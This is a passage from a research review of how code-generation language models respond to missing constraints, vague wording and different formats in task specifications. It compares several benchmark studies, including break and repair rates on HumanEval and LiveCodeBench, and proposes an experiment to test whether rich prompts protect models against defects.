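Some evidence also suggests that a rich specification doesn't protect against every kind of rewording. In *Chain-of-Code Collapse*, Roh, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) had a model retell 100 LiveCodeBench problems as stories, with instructions to leave the examples and constraints unchanged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 26.6 points, while the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, rose by 25.7. These figures call for caution because the paper's results are inconsistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's overall score on the stories is given as 63%, but combining its scores on the easy, medium and hard problems gives 41%.

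### A second measurement with other models

Richter and Papadakis repeated the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They reused the underspecified HumanEval and LiveCodeBench prompts from Akli and colleagues, and Papadakis is an author of both studies. The experiment therefore tests whether the result holds for other models and settings, but any peculiarity in the original mutations would carry over.

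Several settings did change. The HumanEval programs had to pass HumanEval+'s more extensive tests, and the models sampled their programs at a temperature of 0.8. From LiveCodeBench, Richter and Papadakis kept only the 182 problems published after 1 January 2025, the date they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. This reduces the risk that a model has memorized a problem and can solve it however badly the prompt describes it. Akli and colleagues' set went back to May 2023, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page lists a knowledge cutoff of 31 May 2024, so GPT-5-mini may have been trained on about a year's worth of the problems.

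| Model | HumanEval+, original | Net change | LiveCodeBench, original | Net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | −5.0 | 30.8% | −2.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.1% | −12.7 | 28.1% | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.0% | −6.8 | 37.0% | −2.6 |

All three models again lost fewer points on LiveCodeBench, but the gap is much smaller than in the first experiment, and it shrinks further when losses are measured as a share of the original score. By that measure, GPT-4.1-mini lost 15% on HumanEval+ and 10% on LiveCodeBench, and Qwen3-32B lost 10% and 7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a larger share on LiveCodeBench (7%) than on HumanEval+ (5%). With only 182 LiveCodeBench problems, each model's loss there amounts to about four or five tasks, so these percentages are rough.

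Giving the models 25 attempts at each task also narrowed the gap between their losses on the two benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.8 points on HumanEval+ and 3.9 on LiveCodeBench, while Qwen3-32B lost 4.3 and 3.8. Only GPT-4.1-mini still lost far more on HumanEval+, 12.8 points compared with 5.7 on LiveCodeBench.

Underspecification barely changed how often models settled on a single wrong reading of a LiveCodeBench task, but it made this more common on HumanEval+. Using ten programs per task, Richter and Papadakis found that the rate of this detrimental semantic collapse was 0.92 to 1.00 times the rate for the original prompts on LiveCodeBench, and 1.07 to 3.67 times on HumanEval+. GPT-4.1-mini's rate stayed at about 32% on LiveCodeBench but rose from 3% to 11% on HumanEval+.

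However, 32% is a high rate given that the original prompts contain the full contest statement. Richter and Papadakis link this to the problems' difficulty. When they let GPT-4.1-mini ask clarifying questions about the underspecified prompts, it recovered 11.5 of the 12.7 points it had lost on HumanEval+, but only 1.2 of the 2.9 it had lost on LiveCodeBench.

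## Does the difference come from the structure of the specification?

When a requirement is deleted from a rich specification, a model can still solve the task if another part of the specification implies that requirement. Some LiveCodeBench problems have this redundancy, but it may not be why LiveCodeBench scores fell so little. In the data from Akli and colleagues, among tasks the two strongest models had solved with the original prompts, defects made them fail at least as often on LiveCodeBench as on HumanEval. Many of the LiveCodeBench deletions may also have removed information that wasn't needed to write a correct program.

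### How an example can replace a deleted constraint

In LiveCodeBench problem 2811, the k-avoiding array, two sample answers survive the deletion of "distinct positive". For n = 5 and k = 4, the smallest sum is 18. No two numbers may add up to 4, so the array can't contain both 1 and 3, and the cheapest five are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. For n = 2 and k = 6, the answer is 3, from 1 and 2. Other readings of "an array of integers" give other answers:

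| Numbers allowed in the array | n = 5, k = 4 | n = 2, k = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct and positive (the original rule) | 18 | 3 |
| Positive, with repeats | 5 | 2 |
| Distinct, with zero | 14 | 1 |
| Zero and repeats | 0 | 0 |
| Negative numbers | no minimum | no minimum |

Either sample rules out every reading except the original one, so the deletion removes the words but not the information.

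To recover the rule from the samples, the model has to solve a small case under more than one reading and notice which answer matches. It could also write the right program without using the samples. It may recognize the published problem from the name "k-avoiding array", which remains after the deletion, or it may assume positive integers because contest problems often use them. We can't tell from a correct program which of these happened.

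In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models pick up an unstated rule from examples. They wrote 20 kinds of task whose descriptions allow two rules. For instance, "Remove duplicates from a list" doesn't specify whether the result should keep the original order or be sorted. Each model was given the same description and the same three example inputs twice, once with outputs following rule A and once with outputs following rule B. A model "switched" if both programs it wrote followed their assigned rules on new inputs.

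The best of the five models, Qwen3.8-27B, switched in 65.8% of 120 cases. It would usually have chosen rule A anyway, so rule B is the more informative test. The model followed rule B in 21.1% of cases when it was given only the example inputs, 70.3% when it was also given the outputs, and 100% when the description stated the rule. Examples can therefore supply a missing requirement, but less reliably than stating it in the description.

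Two of the models Liang and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, each switched in only 11.1% of cases. Akli and colleagues tested the same two models and found that removing a constraint from LiveCodeBench prompts lowered their scores by just 0.2 and 0.3 points. If these models rarely take a rule from examples, the examples probably don't explain why their scores held steady. The comparison isn't exact, because the model's default assumption may still be correct after many LiveCodeBench deletions, whereas Liang and colleagues also required the model to follow the less usual rule.

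HumanEval's docstrings often contain examples too. Richter and Papadakis credit examples with reducing the effect of missing information on both HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, compared with MBPP. So the presence of examples alone can't explain the difference between HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. For redundancy to explain it, LiveCodeBench's samples, formats and constraint lists would have to repeat the requirement deleted by the mutation more often than HumanEval's docstrings do. Nobody appears to have counted how often this happens.

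### What the attention data show

Akli and colleagues also support their explanation by measuring attention, the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different positions in a text. At each step, the model gives every earlier position a weight, and the weights add up to 1. They took the weights in the model's last layer at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts writing. They averaged these weights over the layer's attention heads, the units that compute weights in parallel, and then added them up for each part of the prompt.

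On HumanEval, 60% to 86% of the attention went to the description, depending on the model. On LiveCodeBench, 30% to 50% went to the input-output format and the samples. Akli and colleagues conclude that models fall back on the format and samples when the description is damaged.

The numbers are weak evidence for that. Formats and samples make up much of a LiveCodeBench prompt, so they would receive a large share of the model's attention even if it were spread evenly over the text. The researchers also measured attention on the original prompts, which doesn't show whether a model attends more to the samples when a constraint is missing. The method also can't cover the two strongest models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, because their weights aren't public.

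Using the last layer is also a problem, because by then a model has already moved information between positions. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, traced this movement with activation patching. They gave a model a damaged input, replaced some of the numbers it had computed with those from the undamaged input, and measured how much this raised or lowered the model's score for the correct answer. Unlike an attention map, this method shows the effect of changing part of the computation.

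In a ten-layer model trained on number sequences, the damaged positions mattered about 20 times as much as the undamaged ones in the first layer. A few layers later the undamaged positions mattered more, and near the end almost the whole effect was at the position where the model gives its answer. Garg and Beck found the same general shift in five pretrained language models on question-answering tasks. When they switched off all eight attention heads in a single layer of the number-sequence model, accuracy stayed close to normal on average across the layers they tried. One layer's attention map is therefore weak evidence of how a model recovers from damage.

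Their experiments didn't involve code, and the damage never changed the right answer. But researchers could use the same method on the k-avoiding problem. They could replace the values the model computes at the sample answers with those from a prompt whose samples give no information about repeats, then check whether the model becomes less likely to write the correct program.

Removing the examples is a simpler test of whether models use them. *StoryCoder* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse without sample inputs and outputs under both prompting methods tested. This shows that the samples help, but they might do so by clarifying the input format rather than by restoring a lost constraint.

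### Break rates on the two benchmarks

Since the net change depends on the original score, break and repair rates give a fairer comparison of the two benchmarks. To calculate them, one can multiply the published scores by the number of tasks to get the number solved originally, and then compare it with the published counts of broken and repaired tasks. With one constraint removed, the calculation gives these rates for three of the ten models:

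| Model and benchmark | Solved tasks that broke | Failed tasks that were repaired | Reported net change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4, HumanEval | 19 of 157 (12%) | 3 of 7 (43%) | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, LiveCodeBench | 69 of 539 (13%) | 54 of 516 (10%) | −1.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, HumanEval | 17 of 158 (11%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | −9.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, LiveCodeBench | 105 of 554 (19%) | 65 of 501 (13%) | −4.0 |
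| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, HumanEval | 24 of 140 (17%) | 4 of 24 (17%) | −12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, LiveCodeBench | 31 of 338 (9%) | 17 of 717 (2%) | −1.4 |

With defective prompts, Claude Sonnet 4 failed almost the same share of the tasks it had previously solved on both benchmarks, but its net loss was more than six times as large on HumanEval as on LiveCodeBench. It had originally failed only seven HumanEval tasks, so it had few to gain. On LiveCodeBench it had failed 516, and solving a tenth of them with the defective prompts offset most of its losses. For this model, the small net loss on LiveCodeBench is therefore not evidence that the longer prompts protected the tasks it could already solve.

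GPT-5-mini broke more often on LiveCodeBench than on HumanEval, although its partly random output may account for some of those breaks. All eight open models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, broke less often on LiveCodeBench. Together, they broke on 23% of their solved HumanEval tasks and 14% of their solved LiveCodeBench tasks. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 combined broke on 11% and 16%, respectively. If rich prompts protect solved tasks, they do so here only for the weaker models.

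Expressing the loss as a share of the original score doesn't solve the problem. Dividing the earlier formula for the net change by the original score P gives

relative change = repair rate × (1 − P) / P − break rate.

Across all ten models, P is about 0.73 on HumanEval and 0.24 on LiveCodeBench. The factor (1 − P) / P is therefore about 0.4 on HumanEval and 3.1 on LiveCodeBench, so the same repair rate offsets over eight times as much breakage on LiveCodeBench. The relative losses in Richter and Papadakis's experiment have the same weakness. It favors the richer prompts, but they still showed no advantage with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

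If the ten models had started from their actual HumanEval scores but broken and repaired tasks at the rates seen on LiveCodeBench, they would have lost about 10 points, close to the 11.8 they actually lost. Taken at face value, this would mean that the gap between the benchmarks comes mostly from their different starting scores, leaving very little for prompt structure to explain.

But the same calculation fails for formatting noise. At the rates it apparently had on LiveCodeBench, formatting noise would have lowered HumanEval scores by almost 9 points, but it lowered them by only about 1. Programs for LiveCodeBench seem to switch between correct and incorrect more easily after any edit, probably because more of its problems are near the limit of what the models can do. We therefore can't assume that rates from one benchmark apply to the other.

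Formatting noise is more useful as a baseline within LiveCodeBench. It broke about 13% of solved tasks there, compared with 15% for a missing constraint, and each defect repaired about 3.7% of failed tasks. A missing constraint therefore did little more damage than formatting noise. On HumanEval it did far more, lowering the score by nearly 12 points, compared with 1 point for formatting noise. This comparison supports LiveCodeBench's resilience better than the net scores do, although formatting noise is an imperfect baseline because it can also garble the examples.

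The open models always take the most probable next token, so rerunning the unchanged prompt would nearly always return the same program. The proper control is a small edit that can't affect the meaning, such as an extra blank line. GPT-5-mini would also need repeated runs of the unchanged prompt.

### What else could explain the small losses?

The baseline suggests that most deletions on LiveCodeBench did little harm, but redundancy is only one possible reason. Another is that the deleted constraint didn't affect the answer. For example, one LiveCodeBench problem asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The mutation deletes the line saying that each road's length is between 1 and 10^9, but the right answer for any given network stays the same, and the tests still use only lengths within that range. Python's integers don't overflow, so a program doesn't need the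 limit to choose a number type.

In the k-avoiding problem, the program needs the missing information and the samples restore it, while in the road problem the program doesn't need it. Both lead to a small loss, so the two cases can't be distinguished by Pass@1 score.

Akli and colleagues classified the deleted constraints in 54 LiveCodeBench tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 failed with the original prompt and solved with the mutated one. In 36 of them, the deletion removed a range of values or a limit on size. These tasks aren't a representative sample, but they do show that the mutations often removed numerical limits. Some of these limits matter, since a programmer uses the maximum input size to work out how fast the program has to be. HumanEval has no separate list of such limits, so a deletion there more often removes part of the required behaviour, such as where to insert a number into a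 list. Removing one constraint may therefore create a much larger defect on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench.

The edits also affect a larger share of a shorter prompt. The vocabulary mutation makes one to five changes whether the prompt is a 231-character docstring or several paragraphs long. Akli and colleagues argue that the amount of change doesn't matter, because HumanEval scores fell at every level of edit distance, a measure of how many characters differ, and larger edits didn't cause larger falls. But this comparison covers only short prompts, so it doesn't show what the same edits would do in a long one.

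Description length does not reliably predict how much a defect lowers performance. MBPP loses little when the vocabulary is made vaguer, which Akli and colleagues attribute in *Defective Task Descriptions* to its short, informal descriptions. Yet they attribute LiveCodeBench's small losses to its long, structured descriptions.

Memorised solutions complicate the comparison further. Akli and colleagues cite earlier research that found an 8% to 18% overlap between HumanEval and training datasets. A model that has memorised a solution can reproduce it even when the prompt lacks a constraint, so memorisation should make HumanEval look more robust to deletions than it is. Renaming a function may make HumanEval look less robust by preventing that recall. Memorisation also raises the original score, so the score has further to fall. Memorisation is therefore a poor explanation for HumanEval's large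 losses from missing constraints, but it could plausibly explain part of its losses from vaguer vocabulary.

LiveCodeBench's difficulty probably matters more. If a model can't work out the algorithm, it fails whether or not the prompt omits a constraint, so the defect has no visible effect. Researchers could check this with the existing data by looking only at LiveCodeBench's easy problems, where the models' original scores should be closer to those on HumanEval. They could also run the existing mutated prompts through one of the best current models, whose much higher score on LiveCodeBench would remove most of the difference in original scores.

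### Experiments that keep the problems the same

A few studies avoid comparing benchmarks by changing the specification of a fixed set of problems. In the study closest to what is needed, *More Than a Score*, Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) wrote 41 prompts for each problem, from a bare function signature to a very detailed description. The problems came from HumanEval and from ParEval, a benchmark of scientific programming tasks in C++.

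Qwen2.5-Coder-14B solved 28.0% of the HumanEval problems from the signature alone, 79.9% from summaries of up to 50 words and 86.0% from summaries of up to 100 words. The most detailed descriptions also gave 86.0%. When Zi and colleagues kept a random 80% of the paragraphs in those detailed descriptions, the score fell to 74.7%. The model therefore did better with a complete summary of at most 100 words than with a detailed description that had gaps.

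On ParEval, the same deletion lowered the model's score from 98.3% to 93.3% for ordinary programs and from 96.7% to 76.7% for parallel programs. The scores on the intact descriptions are somewhat inflated, because the researchers had rewritten 25 of the 120 ParEval descriptions until this model could solve the tasks reliably.

These losses show that detail alone doesn't make a prompt robust. The detailed descriptions explain a solution step by step, so a deleted paragraph may contain a step that appears nowhere else. The redundancy explanation predicts losses in that case. However, Zi and colleagues didn't delete the same requirement from a brief version of each problem, so their results can't show whether the detailed version lost less than a brief one would have.

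*On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues, 2026) also tests defects in structured prompts. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 wrote four small games in Java, each from a prompt with a task description, implementation constraints, a code skeleton and a full list of requirements. The researchers reworded some of the requirements badly, up to 17 of 25 in a dice game. For example, a rule that the player with the most points wins became "After the game has ended, one player shall be the winner." The programs generally passed fewer tests as the number of defects grew, even though the rest of the structure stayed in place. This study didn't include a brief version of the prompts for comparison either.

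*When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) tested a smaller deletion, using a program that reassembles data sent in fragments. The program's specification has seven rules, which together cover nine known attacks. When models wrote the program from the full specification, 9 of 378 attacks succeeded, or 2%. After the researchers deleted the rule on overlapping fragments, 21 of 349 succeeded, or 6%, a difference that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. Deleting the rule on first fragments had a similar but less certain effect, with 18 of 351 attacks succeeding, or 5%. The programs also became weaker against attacks that the deleted rule didn't address. Most attacks still failed, but the remaining rules evidently didn't fully make up for the missing one.

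In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) varied the richness of the specification but did not control its defects. They randomly assigned 72 people to three levels of specification and had each use ChatGPT to solve one of two deliberately vague Python tasks. Participants who had to write out constraints, invariants, edge cases and similar details before prompting had 47.2% fewer failures on hidden tests than those who could prompt freely. This is good evidence that a fuller specification of the same task improves the result. But the participants supplied the missing requirements themselves, and having to think about them may have helped as much as putting them in the prompt. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when a requirement is removed from a full specification.

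### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment appears to test brief and rich versions of the same problems, each with and without the same defect. From those four prompts per problem, one could calculate

protection = (rich with defect − rich without) − (brief with defect − brief without),

where each term is a Pass@1 score. A positive result means that the defect did less harm in the rich version. Break and repair rates should accompany it, because the rich version may start from a higher score.

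Testing whether redundancy is the reason requires two rich versions that look alike but differ in what their examples reveal. In the k-avoiding problem, for example, suppose the defect deletes only the word "distinct". The sample n = 2, k = 6 still shows that repeats aren't allowed. The sample n = 1, k = 6, with the answer 1, has the same form but doesn't show this, because an array of one number can't contain a repeat.

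If redundancy protects the model, the defect should do little harm with the first sample and much more with the second. If it does equally little harm with both, either something else about the longer prompt must be responsible, or the model already treats the numbers as distinct by default. The brief version helps separate these explanations, since a model with that default should also succeed there.

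The deleted requirement must change the correct output for at least one test. Otherwise the experiment would repeat the problem with the road lengths. Each version also needs a harmless edit of about the same size, to show how much results vary by chance, and the problems should be newer than the models' training data.

One program per prompt would be too few for a benchmark as small as HumanEval, which has 164 problems. If tasks broke and recovered about as often as they did in Akli and colleagues' experiment, the estimate of protection would have a standard error of about 3.7 points, so a true difference of 7 points could be mistaken for chance. Sampling each prompt several times would reduce the part of this error that comes from borderline programs, and adding more problems would reduce the rest.

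This experiment would require a modest amount of computation. Three versions of each of 164 problems, each in its original, defective and harmlessly edited form, make 1,476 prompts. With ten samples per prompt, each model would write 14,760 programs. Liang and colleagues generated 57,000 programs for their study of five models.

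## Does structure help by itself, or only the information it carries?

Most of the benefit of a rich specification seems to come from the information in it. A strong model's results usually change little when the same requirements are written as prose, under headings or in a data format, but they often change a great deal when requirements are added or removed. Some formats may help weaker models, but the evidence for this is limited. Nearly all of these experiments measure accuracy, so they don't show whether a good format protects a model from prompt defects.

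The form of a specification is its layout and notation, and its content is the set of requirements it states. Putting the brief request for the second largest distinct number under the headings "Goal", "Input" and "Output" would add no facts, and the result for [7, 7] would still be undefined. The sentence "The list always contains at least two different values" adds a precondition without any structure. Most comparisons of brief and rich prompts change both form and content.

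### The same requirements in different formats

The most direct test keeps the content fixed and changes only the form, as Pereira did in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?* (2026). Each prompt combined a HumanEval problem with a request about code quality, such as making the code fast or easy to read. GPT-5.4 received the request as a single line, as a detailed paragraph based on an international standard for software quality, or as JSON, which presented the paragraph's content in labeled fields. The table gives Pass@1, averaged over ten wordings of each request.

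| Quality requested | One line | Detailed prose | The same details in JSON |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 93.1% | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| Error handling | 95.1% | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Clean structure | 96.8% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Readability | 97.1% | 96.8% | 96.6% |

Prose and JSON results never differed by more than 1.3 points, and no difference was statistically significant. However, these requests don't affect what the function should compute, and GPT-5.4 already solved 94.5% of the problems without any of them. Format could matter more for requirements that determine the right answer, or on problems the model solves less often.

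A test outside programming left more room for differences between formats to show. In *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking* (2025), ten models judged whether published reviews of medical research followed PRISMA, a checklist of what such reviews should report. Their mean accuracy was 45.2% without the checklist in the prompt and between 78.7% and 79.7% with it, whether the checklist was in Markdown, JSON, XML or plain text.

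In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared formats on a harder programming task, rebuilding a command-line program from its documentation and a copy that the model can run but not read. One agent experiments with the program and writes a specification, and a second agent writes the code. On 50 programs, GPT-5.4-mini passed 55.9% of the tests without a specification and 60.7% with one in whatever form the first agent chose. It passed 62.6% when the specification had six prescribed headings, so most of the gain came from having a specification at all. The last 1.9 points may not come from layout either, because headings such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases" could lead the first agent to record more facts.

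Format can matter when a prompt is extremely long, far longer than ordinary programming prompts. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models facts about an invented world as Markdown, plain text, flowing prose or tables. Recall was close to perfect up to at least 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). At 128,000 tokens, one model's accuracy differed by 48 points between its best and worst formats. No format was best overall, and one that suited one model could be the worst for another.

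The main evidence that form can help by itself comes from *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (Canedo, 2026). In each run, one of six models built a small task-management server from one of five specifications, which were meant to contain the same information. One specification was prose, and the others used diagrams or formal notations, such as TypeScript interfaces, which list each function with the types of its inputs and outputs. One of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also scored all the results from 1 to 10, including its own. Average scores varied across the five formats by only 0.17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.92 for GPT-5, but by 0.83 to 2.42 for the four weaker models. The weakest, Gemini 2.5 Flash, implemented 33% of the server's required operations from the prose and all of them from the TypeScript interfaces.

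That last result is striking, but each average comes from only three attempts. Two attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same diagram format scored 9.50 and 7.25, a gap nearly as large as the biggest difference between formats for any model. The best format also varied from model to model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the widest spread, got an unusually low score of 4.50 with the TypeScript interfaces. The formats may not carry quite the same information either, since an interface normally gives the exact type of every input and a prose description often doesn't. Weaker models may well benefit from notation that resembles code, but this experiment is too small to establish that.

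### People who wrote fuller specifications

The experiment by Onagh and Nayebi increased structure and content together. Its 72 participants, who had all taken courses in requirements engineering, used ChatGPT-4o to write one of two Python functions. One function suggests start times for a meeting, and its description mentions typical working hours but doesn't define them. The other checks whether limited resources can satisfy a list of requests, and its description gives no further rules about what counts as a valid allocation.

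A third of the participants could start prompting at once. Another third first filled in a light template with headings for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a full template, which dropped the headings for acceptance criteria and assumptions but added functional requirements, invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and tie-breaking rules. Onagh and Nayebi ran each program on 33 hidden tests, which they had sorted by the kind of mistake each would reveal.

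| | No template | Light template | Full template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean failures out of 33 tests | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 93% | 85% | 31% |
| Failure rate on tests of unsupported assumptions | 58% | 50% | 24% |
| Failure rate on tests of constraints | 76% | 71% | 51% |
| Failure rate on tests of edge cases | 48% | 48% | 31% |

The light template reduced failures by only 8.7%, although it gave participants' notes a clear structure and included a request for constraints. The full template cut invariant violations by about two thirds, but only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

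A simple comparison of the three groups gives p < 0.001 for the main difference. In a model that adjusts for the task, the full template is associated with 0.48 times as many failures as no template (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.93). The p-value for this result is 0.029, but it rises to 0.205 after correction for multiple comparisons, so the result is no longer significant.

But that interval looks too wide. The published figures imply that programs in the same group typically differed from the group's average by about five failures. With 24 people per group, a gap of ten failures between the two averages would almost never arise by chance. The adjusted model apparently assumes far more variation than there was, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

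The cause of the difference is less clear. The full template has headings for constraints, invariants, edge cases and tie-breaking rules, and the hidden tests fall into categories with nearly the same names. The template therefore directed participants towards the kinds of behaviour the tests would check. A template with headings for speed or security might have produced equally detailed specifications but a much smaller improvement.

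To find out which parts of a specification mattered, Onagh and Nayebi also compared the odds of passing a test (passes divided by failures) with and without each part. The odds were 2.80 times as high with functional requirements, 2.62 times with invariants, 2.62 times with forbidden behaviour, 1.99 times with tie-breaking rules and 1.48 times with exception handling. The ratio was 1.36 for constraints, which wasn't significant, and 0.37 for acceptance criteria.

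These ratios are poor evidence about individual parts, because the templates largely determined which parts a specification had. Participants with the full template passed 21.62 tests on average and failed 11.38, while those with the light template passed 13.33 and failed 19.67. Comparing the two groups gives

(21.62 / 11.38) / (13.33 / 19.67) = 2.80,

which is exactly the ratio for functional requirements. Acceptance criteria probably look harmful because only the light template had a heading for them. Onagh and Nayebi themselves treat the ratios as associations and not as causes.

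Another possible cause is that the full template changed how participants thought about the task, and there are signs that it did. They overestimated their score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points without a template and underestimated it by 22 with the full template.

Participants also left much of their specifications out of the prompts they gave the model. On average, those with the full template mentioned 60% of their specification's elements in their prompts, and those with the light template mentioned 45%. People who reused more of their specification had fewer failures (14.06 compared with 19.46), but this difference wasn't significant after adjustment.

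Onagh and Nayebi found that the full template's advantage remained after they accounted for participants' Python skill and familiarity with language models, and also after they accounted for the number, length and purpose of the prompts. The group using the full template therefore probably didn't do better just because it was more skilled or tried harder at prompting. These checks can't rule out that the group did better because it thought better about the task, and Onagh and Nayebi describe their result as an effect of "explicit specification work", which includes planning and reflection.

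In a second phase, everyone had to add a new rule, such as that Friday meetings must not start after 15:00. After this change, 2 of the 24 programs in the group without a template failed tests they had passed before, as did 2 with the light template and 4 with the full one. The reported averages correspond to about 2, 9 and 4 lost tests, respectively. The full template's group also had nearly twice as many passing tests to lose as the group without a template. With only eight affected programs, there is no good evidence that fuller specifications made the change safer or riskier.

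### More detail for the same problem

Zi and colleagues varied the amount of detail in the prompt, without human participants. The table shows how Qwen2.5-Coder-14B did on HumanEval and on ParEval's problems for OpenMP, a tool that divides a program's work among several processor cores.

| Prompt | HumanEval | ParEval, OpenMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Function signature only | 28.0% | 48.3% |
| The benchmark's original prompt | 86.6% | 66.7% |
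| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1% | 80.0% |
| Full description | 86.0% | 96.7% |

The full descriptions raised the OpenMP score by 30 points over the original prompts and left the HumanEval score almost unchanged. GPT-4.1 wrote these descriptions from the reference solutions, with instructions to describe the function step by step, so they contain a different kind of information from constraints or contracts. The OpenMP gain is therefore not enough to conclude that hard problems need richer specifications.

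One ParEval problem asks for an inverse Fourier transform, a calculation that turns a signal's frequencies back into the signal, and supplies a function for the forward transform. The original prompt states the goal and gives an example. The full description explains the method, which is to flip the sign of each number's imaginary part, apply the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the number of elements. Even the 25-word summary includes all four steps. Someone who can write either version has already solved the hard part of the problem, so a customer who knows only what the program should do couldn't write one.

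Selection also affects the 96.7% score. Zi and colleagues rewrote 25 ParEval descriptions so that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B would succeed at least 80% of the time, and 19 of them were for the 60 OpenMP problems. If those 19 had always failed before the rewrite, the score would have been at most 68%, hardly better than with the original prompts. It was probably higher than that, since a prompt that worked 70% of the time would also have needed editing. Zi and colleagues report no such edits for HumanEval, so the contrast between the two benchmarks looks larger than it should.

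A smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, is a fairer test because it wasn't used to select the prompts. It solved 30.0% of the OpenMP problems from the original prompts and 42.9% from the full descriptions with a fifth of their paragraphs removed. On HumanEval, the same change lowered its score from 65.9% to 58.7%. The step-by-step detail therefore seems to help with parallel programming, although the selection of prompts probably exaggerates the benefit.

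The drop on HumanEval from 92.1% with the 200-word summaries to 86.0% with the full descriptions amounts to ten problems. Every model Zi and colleagues tested dipped slightly at this point, so chance is unlikely to explain it. They suggest that very long prompts may contain too much redundancy or overload the model. If they are right about redundancy, the repetition that might protect a model from a missing requirement could slightly reduce its accuracy when nothing is missing. Another possible explanation is that a different model, Qwen3-8B, improved the text as it wrote the summaries, for example by keeping the function's purpose and dropping confusing details of one particular solution.

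Zi and colleagues also labelled the contents of their summaries. Input and output specifications, edge cases and step-by-step instructions became much more common as the summaries grew longer and the scores rose. Zi and colleagues didn't remove these elements one at a time, so we don't know which ones raised the scores.

### Wrong words or missing facts?

If content matters more than form, clumsy wording should do less harm than a missing fact. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu et al., 2025) tested this with 1,749 prompts written by 80 students who had taken a single programming course. The students saw a function's signature and a few test cases, and had to describe the function so that a model could write it. The model saw the signature and the description but not the test cases.

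To test wording, the researchers replaced one technical term at a time in 953 of the prompts, for example "integers" with "whole numbers". They tested 65 replacements on GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. Replacing a student's unusual term with the standard one never produced a reliable improvement. Replacing standard terms with looser ones sometimes lowered the pass rate, usually only slightly.

The largest losses came from calling a list a "set", which in Python is a different kind of collection that has no order and can't contain repeats. All three models also did worse when "print" or "display" replaced "return", because a function that prints its answer doesn't pass it back to the program that called it. These substitutions changed what the prompt requested, so the losses aren't purely effects of style.

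Vaguer vocabulary lowered HumanEval scores more in the experiment by Akli and colleagues than in the one by Lucchetti and colleagues. However, the mutation Akli and colleagues used could also alter the function signature, while Lucchetti and colleagues changed a single concept and kept the signature intact.

To study missing facts, experienced teachers listed the "clues" that a prompt for each problem needs. One problem is to write a function that computes a grocery bill from a list of items and a sales tax rate. A student explained the multiplication, sum and tax correctly, but the generated program failed a test. For a total of 14.43 before 7% tax, it returned 15.4401 instead of 15.44. The student added a sentence about rounding to two decimal places, and the next program passed.

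Students' final prompts succeeded 90% of the time with code-davinci-002, the older model that the students used, when they contained every clue, and 29% of the time when at least one was missing. With GPT-4o, the rates were 86% and 46%, so the stronger model filled some of the gaps but far from all of them. Some incomplete prompts succeeded because of a small form of redundancy, where an informative name in the function signature supplied the missing clue.

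These percentages don't prove that the missing clue caused each failure. The teachers based the lists partly on successful prompts, and students who leave out a fact may also describe the rest badly. The students' edits are further evidence that missing clues matter, though. Many students got stuck in cycles, where a revised prompt brought back a wrong result they had already seen. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 33 added a clue or more detail, and only 7 made a trivial change of wording.

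Wording occasionally decides the outcome even when the prompt contains every necessary fact. One student wrote "If the key is a planet" for a function whose input was a dictionary called "planets". The model turned this into a check that the key was in the dictionary. Every key passes that check, so the program included entries that weren't planets.

Midolo, Tufano and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, found a similar pattern in prompts that models had repaired. They took tasks that a model had failed in all ten attempts and showed it the test errors until it produced a correct program. The model then rewrote the original prompt to elicit a correct program, and the researchers examined 627 rewrites that worked at least once in ten attempts.

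The rewrites mostly added information. The model supplied details of the algorithm in 57% of them, clarified the input or output format in 44%, added examples in 24% and added postconditions in 23%. One original prompt mentioned Jacobsthal numbers without defining them, and the new version included the formula. Changes to wording alone were much rarer. Firmer language, such as "must" instead of "should", appeared in 9% of the rewrites, and more consistent variable names in 3%. Midolo and colleagues didn't test the additions separately, so some may have been unnecessary.

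### Can a better format protect against a defect?

The studies by Onagh, Zi and Lucchetti are good evidence that missing information causes many failures. They are weaker evidence that form is unimportant, because only Lucchetti and colleagues tried to change form alone, by replacing words. The comparisons of prose with JSON and other formats add some evidence about form, but they involve either easy problems or few attempts.

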